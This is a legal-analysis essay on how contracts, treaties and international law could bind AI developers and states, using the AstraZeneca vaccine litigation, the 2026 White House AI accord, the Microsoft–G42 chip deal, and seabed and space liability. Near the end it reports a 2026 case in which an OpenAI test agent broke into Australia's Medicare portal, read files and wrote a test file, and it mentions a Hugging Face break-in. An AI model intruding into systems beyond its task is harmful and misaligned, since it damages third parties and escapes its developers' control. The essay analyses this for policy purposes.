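The Commission sued in Brussels and asked for an emergency order for 90 million more doses by the end of June. On 18 June 2021 the judge ordered 50 million by 27 September, in three instalments, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, more than five times the price of a dose.

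Most public accounts of the court's reasoning come from the parties. The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) quotes the order at length. The judge found that AstraZeneca had deliberately kept a factory in Oxford for Britain, although the factory's yield was twice that of the other sites. She found that a "normally diligent and prudent" company would not have done so in the same crisis, and that AstraZeneca had apparently broken its warranty.

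AstraZeneca welcomed the order too. It had delivered more than 40 million doses since the end of March, which counted towards the 50 million. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*, the court had refused the EU any priority over other customers and accepted that the company's difficulties had contributed substantially to the delay. DW reported an EU lawyer's view that AstraZeneca still had to do its best to deliver all 300 million doses, but without a precise timetable.

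The two sides settled in September, before a full trial. According to Alliance News' *AstraZeneca and EU reach settlement over vaccine dispute*, AstraZeneca agreed to deliver 60 million doses by the end of that month, 75 million by the end of the year and another 65 million by March 2022, with capped rebates for late doses. By the time they settled, the vaccine worked and the factories were running, so AstraZeneca could accept firm dates that would have been reckless a year earlier.

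An AI contract could include that change from the start. A developer might owe only best efforts to build a reliable shutdown mechanism, and then a fixed duty to install it in every data centre within 90 days after it passes an agreed test. The dispute is also a reason to ask any firm with scarce chips, engineers or auditors what it has already promised to other customers. An efforts clause can be enforced against a company that has the means to perform and chooses not to use them, but it is much less effective at securing delivery by a particular date.

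### "Each company should"

The best-known safety promises that AI companies have made to governments are not in contracts. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories "believe each company should" have four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

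*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from an agreement of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), because nobody could prove such words false. Its author worked at CFIUS, a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In the pact, the companies used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly about standards.

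This criticism is slightly too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But the Accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still meet its commitment.

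The companies and the administration met again on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. These are clear outcomes, even if no court can enforce them. However, the companies promised only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. Theft and software bugs can't prevent a board committee from meeting, so it is hard to see why this promise needed softer wording than the one about hiring an auditor.

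In May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether they had done so, and several had published nothing when the Paris summit opened. Those companies received some criticism but faced no legal consequences.

The Seoul companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. In form, this is an obligation of result, stricter than almost anything in the Accord. But each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

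CFIUS can demand more because a company usually needs its approval to close a deal safely. By law, its agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In 2024 it announced that T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, had paid a $60 million penalty for breaching one of these agreements. T-Mobile had fallen short of a standard of care by failing to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to sensitive data. It had also failed to report some incidents promptly, a step it could simply have taken.

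| Promise | Kind | Who sets the standard? | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord: four layers of control | Non-binding, though companies are "committed" | Mostly each company | Bad publicity |
| December timetable: hire an auditor | Fixed, non-binding | Each company picks its auditor | Bad publicity |
| December timetable: board committee meets | Effort, non-binding | Each company | Bad publicity |
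| Seoul: publish a framework | Fixed, non-binding | Each company | Bad publicity |
| Seoul: no model above the thresholds | Fixed, non-binding | Each company | Bad publicity |
| CFIUS agreement | Either kind, binding | The committee, after negotiation | Penalties, and possibly further conditions |

The third column matters as much as the second. A company may be less restrained by a fixed promise to meet a standard it writes itself than by a promise to make an effort that someone else will judge.

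CFIUS's authority comes from foreign investment, however, so an American developer with only American investors has no reason to negotiate with it. To get similar agreements from such a firm, the government would have to offer or withhold something else, such as a large public contract or an export licence.

### Chips for Abu Dhabi

Export licences gave the American government that kind of influence over a deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, which would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. American officials had worried about G42's links with China, and G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

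Microsoft and G42 backed their deal with what Microsoft called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the two companies made the promises, in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft described the agreement as binding and said it covered security and responsible use of AI. The full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 guaranteed that no barred user would reach the chips or only promised to take precautions.

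Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and take it to arbitration in London. An arbitration award is enforceable in most countries, so Microsoft would not have to sue in the Emirates. But Microsoft part-owns G42 and Smith joined its board, so Microsoft may be slow to accuse its partner. Nothing public suggests that another government could start the arbitration itself.

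The chips also needed licences from the US Commerce Department. Axios reported in December 2024 that one licence required Microsoft to "prevent" certain people from entering its Emirati facility, including staff of organisations headquartered in China. American regulators can impose civil penalties for export violations regardless of fault, so it would be risky for Microsoft to read "prevent" as "try to prevent".

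Microsoft has therefore made one promise to the US government and received another from G42. If it owes the government a result but G42 owes it only reasonable efforts, Microsoft bears the loss when a barred user gains access despite those efforts. Microsoft can close this gap by requiring G42 to guarantee whatever G42 controls, such as who holds a key to the building. The US government should care about the gap too, because a penalty on Microsoft gives G42's guards no direct reason to check more carefully.

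The amount of hardware has grown. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had chips in the Emirates equivalent to about 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

### A yardstick for effort

If a contract requires reasonable efforts, a tribunal needs to know what reasonable firms do. The vaccine contract compared AstraZeneca with similar companies, but only a handful of firms resemble a frontier developer or a big cloud provider. If they are all careless, a firm could be just as careless and still meet the standard.

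The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) provides an outside standard, with six steps for corporate due diligence. A firm builds responsible conduct into its policies, identifies possible harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, reports its actions, and helps repair damage where appropriate. The guidance covers AI developers, users, investors, chip makers and cloud providers.

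The steps would expose some kinds of neglect in the case of the shell company that rented 1,000 chips. A provider that had never considered that a barred user might hide behind another firm would struggle with the second step. A provider that had noticed the danger in January but changed nothing by June would fail the third.

The guidance is less useful in close cases. It is voluntary, and the OECD warns that its practical examples are neither a complete checklist nor suitable for every situation. Most of them concern firms that build and operate AI systems, so fewer apply to cloud providers. A provider also can't tell from the guidance how many company registers to search before renting out a thousand chips. A contract could adopt the six steps as a minimum and list the checks that matter most, such as identifying the person who ultimately owns each large customer.

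### Money, audits and switching off

An injured party normally claims damages, but damages work poorly for security promises. When the barred laboratory rents the chips, the supplier loses almost nothing and may even sell more chips, while the people at risk are not parties to the contract.

The parties can instead agree in advance on the sum the provider owes for a breach. If the provider charges $2 per chip per hour, it earns $576,000 from the shell company's twelve-day rental. If the supplier discovers only one such customer in ten, an agreed sum below about $5.8 million leaves a dishonest provider better off on average. The provider gains less from dishonesty if honest customers would have rented the same chips.

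The law that governs the contract affects whether a court would enforce that sum. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts have enforced an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance. A supplier has a strong interest in keeping advanced chips away from a barred laboratory. American courts usually ask whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of the claimant's own loss, which is harder to show when the supplier loses little from a breach.

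Audit rights make the other remedies possible if they cover the right information. The Commission could send accountants to check what each dose cost AstraZeneca. The contract also allowed an independent expert to see manufacturing data, but only if AstraZeneca was free to share it. DW reported that at a hearing in May 2021, the EU's lawyer complained that the Commission couldn't fully understand the situation from the company's information until mid-March. A chip contract would repeat this mistake if it let a party inspect the machines but not the customer records.

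Suspension is faster than either. The vaccine contract let the EU withhold payment for late doses, but the EU needed the doses more than the money. A chip supplier has much more leverage because it can withhold the next delivery. That threat works only while the AI provider wants more chips, and it doesn't affect chips already delivered. A cloud provider can act more directly by cutting off a customer within minutes.

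Suspension also creates risks. A supplier that suspends deliveries on a false suspicion may be in breach, and a provider that cuts off the wrong customer could shut down a hospital's systems. But if the contract allows suspension only after carelessness is proved, the barred laboratory may have trained its model by then.

The contract can solve this by attaching different standards to different remedies. The supplier could suspend deliveries on reasonable suspicion that a barred user has access, even if the provider did nothing wrong, and an independent expert would review the suspension within a week. The provider would owe the agreed sum only if it had skipped a required check or otherwise failed to take reasonable care. A careful provider deceived by a shell company would lose a week's deliveries but would not owe the $5.8 million.

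## How far can a state answer for technology that private firms develop?

A country harmed by a foreign company's AI system usually has no contract under which it could sue that company, so it is likely to complain to the company's government. That government will probably reply that a private firm caused the harm.

### When does a firm's act count as the state's?

Attribution is the set of legal rules for when an act counts as the act of a state. The acts of ministries, courts and armed forces count, but those of a private laboratory normally don't, even if the government is its biggest customer.

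The International Law Commission's 2001 articles contain a few exceptions. A state answers for a company that exercises governmental powers under the state's law, such as a firm that runs a prison. It also answers for a company that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. Judges apply the control test strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it didn't treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because Nicaragua hadn't proved that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses happened. After that ruling, a subsidy or an export licence would hardly make a government responsible for an AI company's act, and a government shareholding wouldn't by itself either.

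A state can also become responsible for a private act by endorsing it afterwards. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and refused to end it, and the Court held in 1980 that the occupation had become an act of the state. A government would run the same risk if it knowingly kept and used files that a local company's AI agent had copied from a foreign ministry.

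A government that runs the AI system itself has much less room to deny responsibility. States answer for their own agencies even when those agencies exceed their orders. A state therefore probably couldn't escape responsibility by showing that nobody had told its intelligence service's AI agent to break in.

For private developers, the state answers only for its own failure to regulate them, so it has to pay only for harm that this failure caused.

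### What the firm knows and the ministry doesn't

It is harder to judge whether a government has failed to regulate AI than most other industries, because the firm holds nearly all the relevant information. People who live near a pulp mill can test the river for pollution, but outsiders cannot see what an AI agent did during a firm's internal test, and the firm itself may not have checked. A law that requires firms to report incidents reduces this problem. Once it is in force, a ministry that does not know about an incident must explain whether the firm broke the law by not reporting it or the ministry failed to read the report.

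AI firms also set the state of the art, which creates a problem that careful drafting does little to solve. A regulator judging whether one developer's containment is good enough can compare it with the methods of a few rivals, but those methods are partly secret. The regulator could demand something better than current practice only if it employs engineers who can tell what is possible, and the firms pay such engineers far more than a ministry does.

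Several governments may share responsibility for the same model. A company can have its headquarters in one country, train the model in a second and serve customers from data centres in a third. A state's duty to prevent harm generally covers activities in its territory or under its control, so each of the three governments must take some care, but only over its own part of the work. Each can also blame the other two, and the company can move work to the country with the least demanding rules.

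Finally, the state may lack the legal power to control what the firm does. The *Alabama* award against Britain established that weak domestic law is no excuse, but a constitution is harder to change than a statute. American appeals courts have held that computer source code can be protected speech, so a ban on publishing model weights might fail in an American court. The United States would then be in breach of a treaty that required the ban, and its government could do little to correct the breach.

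However, states choose most of the gaps in their legal power. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and that California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. The order had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. A state that gave up such a power would struggle to use the lack of it as a defence.

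### A mining company and its sponsor

The most detailed ruling on how far a state must answer for private firms concerns mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if it has a contract from the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, sponsored the company Nauru Ocean Resources, but then became concerned about its own potential liability. It pointed out that liability for damage at sea could cost a poor country more than it owned, whereas a country with a mine on land generally risks only what it already has.

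Nauru asked the Authority to seek legal advice, and the Authority's council put three general questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Chamber answered in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). "The Area" is the Convention's name for the deep seabed. The decision was the Chamber's first and was unanimous, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011).

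The Convention requires a sponsoring state to "ensure" that its contractor follows the rules. In paragraph 110, the judges read this as an obligation of conduct. The state must "exercise best possible efforts", but it does not promise that the contractor will always comply. They explained in paragraph 112 that drafters often use "ensure" when it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a private person, but equally unsatisfactory to excuse it because private acts aren't attributable to it. The judges also relied on the French and Spanish texts, whose verbs, *veiller à* and *velar*, suggest watchfulness more clearly than the English. Negotiators who want an AI clause to guarantee a result should therefore also check the translations.

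A sponsor owes stricter care for riskier activities. Looking for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it (para. 117). Even when the science is incomplete, a sponsor fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications" of a danger (para. 131). By analogy, a government would owe more care over an AI agent with tools and internet access than over a model that answers questions in a sealed test, and it could not wait to act until researchers agreed about the danger.

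The sponsor must pass laws, back them with administrative measures, and keep both under review. A contract with the company isn't enough (paras. 223–226). Other states couldn't enforce it and might never see it, so they couldn't check whether the sponsor had met its obligations. A government that promised in a treaty to ensure that its AI companies behave would have the same problem if it relied only on a voluntary agreement with them.

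Sponsoring states also have duties of their own, including applying a precautionary approach and ensuring that victims of pollution can claim compensation in their courts. A state that breaches one of these duties cannot excuse itself by showing that it supervised the contractor properly (para. 207).

Nauru had hoped for gentler treatment as a developing country, but the Chamber applied the same general standard to rich and poor sponsors. It accepted that the precautionary approach may require more of states with more scientific and technical capability. The judges warned that under a looser standard for poor countries, companies from rich ones could set up subsidiaries there to get lighter rules, creating sponsors "of convenience" (para. 159). The warning didn't cover states outside the Convention. Nauru Ocean Resources later became a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, which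 applied in April 2025 for permission to mine under the law of the United States, which has never joined the Convention. AI developers could similarly avoid a treaty by operating under the law of a state that hasn't joined it.

### The loss that nobody owes

The Chamber also found that a sponsoring state must pay compensation only if it failed in its own duties, damage occurred, and the claimant proves that the failure caused the damage. The judges rejected strict liability and held that a state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures owes no compensation for what its contractor did.

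If a careful state sponsors a company that causes damage worth 1,000 but has only 300, the victims receive 300 and no one else has to pay the remaining 700. The same is true if the state was careless but its carelessness did not cause the damage. Some governments argued to the Chamber that the sponsor should cover whatever the contractor couldn't pay. The Chamber found no basis for this in the Convention or in general international law, and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund instead (paras. 205 and 209). The Authority included a compensation fund in its 2019 draft of the mining rules, but its members were still arguing over the draft six years later.

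This part of the opinion is weaker authority for AI than the judges' reading of "ensure". Article 139 of the Convention explicitly exempts careful states, so the judges were applying a choice the drafters had already made. The drafters of an AI agreement could make the opposite choice, as the drafters of space law did.

### Rockets

The Soviet Union wanted to reserve outer space for governments, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was the compromise. Companies may operate in space, but states "bear international responsibility for national activities" there, whether public or private. The appropriate state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. Many lawyers read Article VI as an exception to the ordinary rules of attribution, so that a company's breach in space counts as the state's. Others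 think the state only has to make sure the company complies.

The 1972 Liability Convention has a clearer rule on damage. A state that launches an object is "absolutely liable" if the object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if the state was careful, although it may owe less if the claimant was grossly negligent. Any state that procures the launch, or whose territory or facility is used for it, also counts as a launching state, and the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If the damage happens in space, such as to another satellite, the state pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault.

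The best-known claim arose in January 1978, when a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million towards the cost of finding and removing the debris. It received C$3 million in a 1981 settlement that did not resolve whether such costs count as "damage" under the convention.

### What would carry over to AI?

Space and seabed law both tie each company to a state before it starts work. An AI agreement could do the same by forbidding training runs above a threshold unless a state had certified the developer and agreed to supervise it. If a company worked in several countries, its victims would then know which state to complain to. Other states should keep their own duties, though, because the certifying state may be unable to inspect a data centre abroad.

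Absolute liability carries over to AI less easily. A launch happens at a known place and time, and a piece of a rocket can often be traced. An AI system may run in thousands of copies, some of them modified by people other than the developer. If a criminal in one country uses a model from a second on servers in a third, it isn't obvious which country is the "launching" state. The space rule could treat all three as liable and let them divide the compensation among themselves later. But a state is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for a model that anyone can download. Such liability would be easier to accept for a developer's own internal agents, which are supposed to stay under its control.

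Governments also agreed to absolute liability when launches were rare and states carried out most of them, so they were mostly agreeing to pay for damage caused by their own rockets. AI development is already a large private industry, and the governments that host it have more to lose from such a rule than the two superpowers thought they had in 1972.

### How the first AI treaty reached companies

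Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, and how to cover private firms was one of the hardest questions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began the talks in 2022 and included non-members such as the United States, Canada and Japan. The United States and some of its allies wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies, while the European Union wanted it to cover companies as well.

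The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, sets a stricter duty for government use of AI than for private use. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which method it has chosen. The duty to make this declaration is fixed, and anyone can check whether a party has met it. The duty to address risks from companies is a loose duty of conduct, because each government chooses its own measures. The convention also does not cover national defence.

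A company such as OpenAI, testing a model for its own purposes, would fall under the looser rule. The convention isn't yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. By September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported. The Union isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the Council's members still had to ratify, plus one more party, whether a member or not.

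Portfolio describes an argument by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far governments have used it mainly to signal support. Under the general law of treaties, however, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. That would rule out extreme conduct, but it doesn't require the signatory to start regulating companies.

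### Do states already owe care over AI?

Without a treaty in force, a harmed country has to rely on general international law, which Coco and Dias think is sufficient. They argue that lawyers have spent too long debating whether due diligence is a principle, an obligation or a standard, and should instead ask what states must prevent. They describe a "patchwork" of protective duties from different areas of law, each of which requires states to take care. These duties apply whatever technology causes the harm, even if no individual can be held accountable for it.

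The most general of these comes from the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Coco and Dias point out that the act need not come from a state, so a private hacker's intrusion can trigger the duty. By their reasoning, an intrusion by a private company's AI agent could too. They wrote the chapter in 2021, before companies had agents that could break into computers on their own, but the argument doesn't depend on the kind of AI.

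Israel and Argentina take the contrary view, that no general duty of diligence exists in cyberspace, and the United States also doubts that one does. A customary rule exists only if states behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, and governments that help each other trace hackers mostly treat this as voluntary cooperation. The disagreement is partly about whether a general rule extends to a new field without separate state practice. If *Corfu Channel* laid down a rule for all uses of territory, the rule covers computers unless states have agreed to exclude them. If each new field needs its own practice, the duty is hard to establish, because there is little practice for cyberspace and hardly any for AI agents. The first approach seems closer to how courts treat general rules, since nobody asks for separate practice before applying the ban on the use of force to a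 new weapon. But a harmed state can't rely on it while governments as important as the American one disagree.

Druzin and colleagues look instead to human rights law for a duty to address the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that states have a positive duty to protect life, and that the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law. They conclude that the two together oblige governments to regulate AI even though nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extinction.

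The first step goes further than the seabed judges did. The Chamber saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. The version it applied, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, also concerns environmental damage and calls for "cost-effective" measures. Druzin and colleagues need a broader principle that covers any threat to human existence.

The second step has better support. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated human rights by failing to adopt adequate climate rules. The ruling shows that judges will treat a failure to regulate as a violation. However, the court based its decision on the right to private and family life and didn't decide separately on the right to life. It could also rely on climate science, which is far more settled than forecasts about AI.

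Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or under its control, so foreign victims usually have difficulty relying on them. This limit matters less for extinction, because a government that failed to prevent it would also have failed to protect its own population. The human rights argument is much less useful to a foreign government whose server has been hacked. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate but does not settle whether a government must license developers, cap their training runs or merely inspect them.

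Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, makes a more modest proposal about what such regulation might contain. It concerns harm that builds up from many small operations, such as AI-enabled influence campaigns and surveillance, none of which is clearly illegal on its own. The duty under international law stays with the state, and Luo doesn't claim that cloud companies owe one themselves. The state carries out its duty by regulating the companies that supply computing power, which can identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and cut off access. Each provider's obligations would depend on the danger, what it knows, and how much control it has over the customer.

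This partly solves the problem of knowledge, because a ministry can learn from a cloud company what a developer hasn't told it. It works best against unknown customers who rent chips under false names. It helps less when a well-known developer misjudges its own test, because the cloud company sees nothing unusual in the developer's work.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

A case from 2026, which no tribunal has considered, shows what these approaches would mean in practice. The analysis below considers how the rules might apply and does not find that anyone broke them.

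On 18 June 2026, US time, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked some of the safeguards on public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, where it read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

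OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reported that three other Australian agencies may have been affected, though this was unconfirmed at the time.

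OpenAI is a private company and no public evidence suggests that the American government ordered the test, so the intrusion was almost certainly not an act of the United States. The question is what obligations the United States had regarding it.

Australia would first have to show that a duty of conduct exists, which the United States doubts, and then that the intrusion was contrary to Australia's rights. Many governments would call the intrusion a violation of sovereignty if a state had carried it out, but Britain, for one, doesn't accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyberspace.

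If Australia got past both points, its complaint about June would still be weak. Even OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and the attack on Hugging Face, which showed how far such agents could go, came a month later. The United States had a law against hacking that can apply to computers abroad. But that law punishes people who break in intentionally, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia could argue that a careful government would have noticed this gap and required developers to isolate their tests.

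The complaint about August and September is stronger. After the Hugging Face break-in, officials had a specific reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents had broken in anywhere else, and to insist that it warn the victims. Albania lost the *Corfu Channel* case largely because it hadn't warned approaching ships about the mines. It isn't clear when anyone in Washington learned of the Medicare intrusion. If officials knew in August and said nothing, the comparison with Albania is close. If they didn't know, Australia would have to argue that the United States should have had a law requiring OpenAI to tell them. California's law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion, since nobody was hurt.

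Suppose instead that a treaty imposed a duty of result, with each party guaranteeing that no AI system run from its territory would enter another party's government computers without permission. If the agent was running on American servers, the United States would have been in breach on 18 June, and Australia would need little evidence beyond OpenAI's own email to prove it. But if the treaty said only that each party shall "ensure" this, a tribunal could follow the seabed opinion and ask what the United States had done to prevent the intrusion.

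Under a rule like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States would have had to authorise OpenAI's testing and supervise it continuously. It apparently did neither for this test, which would be a breach even without the intrusion. On the broader reading of the article, the United States would also be responsible for the intrusion as if it had carried it out itself. Absolute liability would add little in this case, because the 1972 Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, which does not include reading some files.

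| Rule | Was the United States in breach? | What might Australia recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Doubtful for June, more plausible for the late warning | Little, unless an earlier warning would have saved it money |
| Result | Yes, from 18 June | The cost of investigating and repairing the portal |
| Space model | Yes, for not authorising the test, and perhaps for the intrusion itself | Perhaps the same costs, if they count as damage |

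Australia's own conduct could reduce these sums, because a tribunal may lower compensation when the victim's negligence contributed to the loss. Cyprus Mail reports that Australia's investigation would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

A narrow duty to notify would probably have helped Australia more than any of the three. If OpenAI had been required to tell the US government within 24 hours, and the US government to tell Australia within another 24, the warning would have arrived by 14 August. Australia has since set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether its law is "fit for purpose", and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. That legislation could bind OpenAI's business in Australia, but it would not give Australian inspectors the right to enter a laboratory in California.

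### Who should pay when the state was careful?

The Medicare intrusion seems to have caused little financial loss. A worse one might put victims in the same position as those in the mining example, who lost 1,000 but could recover only 300 because the sponsoring state had met its obligations. Drafters can deal with the unrecovered 700 in several ways.

Licensing lets a government decide who may take a risk and on what terms, though it doesn't raise any money by itself. The seabed judges mentioned financial viability among the things a sponsoring state's law might cover. The United States, for example, would owe other countries for damage from a crashed rocket, so since 1988 it has required launch companies to insure against third-party claims, up to $500 million. Congress also provided for the government to cover a further layer of claims, if Congress votes the money. A state that has to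 pay for a company's mistakes has a strong reason to inspect the company first. However, an AI regulator would depend on the developer for much of the information it needs before granting a licence.

A treaty could also put duties on the firms, though treaties rarely do this directly. Seabed contractors come close, because they sign a contract with an international body and are liable for the actual damage they wrongfully cause. More often, states promise that their courts will hear claims against companies. Under the oil pollution treaties, a shipowner is liable for a spill without proof of fault, up to a limit. Under similar rules for AI, victims could sue the party that knew most about the system and would not have to argue over whether a government had been diligent, but they could still collect only 300.

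Compulsory insurance raises that amount. If the company had to carry cover of 500, the victims could collect 800. But it is hard to decide how much cover to require when nobody knows how large the losses might be. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japanese law required the plant's operator to have cover of 120 billion yen. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times that cover, and the operator could pay it only with government support. Insurers have even less experience of AI disasters than they had of nuclear ones, so they may refuse to cover the worst cases or charge more than smaller developers can afford.

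A compensation fund could pay the last 200. Under the oil treaties, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year contribute to an international fund, which pays when the shipowner's money runs out. An AI fund could similarly charge developers according to the compute they use. It could also pay when investigators can't tell whose model did the damage, since liability and insurance both fail when there is nobody to claim against. But a careless developer would pay the same levy as a careful one, so the fund would need the right to recover its money from firms that broke the rules.

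None of these would make much difference to a loss of 100,000. Only governments could pay a substantial share of a loss that large, and a treaty could make the state that licensed the developer liable for whatever the company, its insurer and the fund couldn't cover. Nauru objected that a small country can't afford such a promise. That is a good objection for Nauru, but it is less convincing from the wealthy countries where most frontier developers are based.
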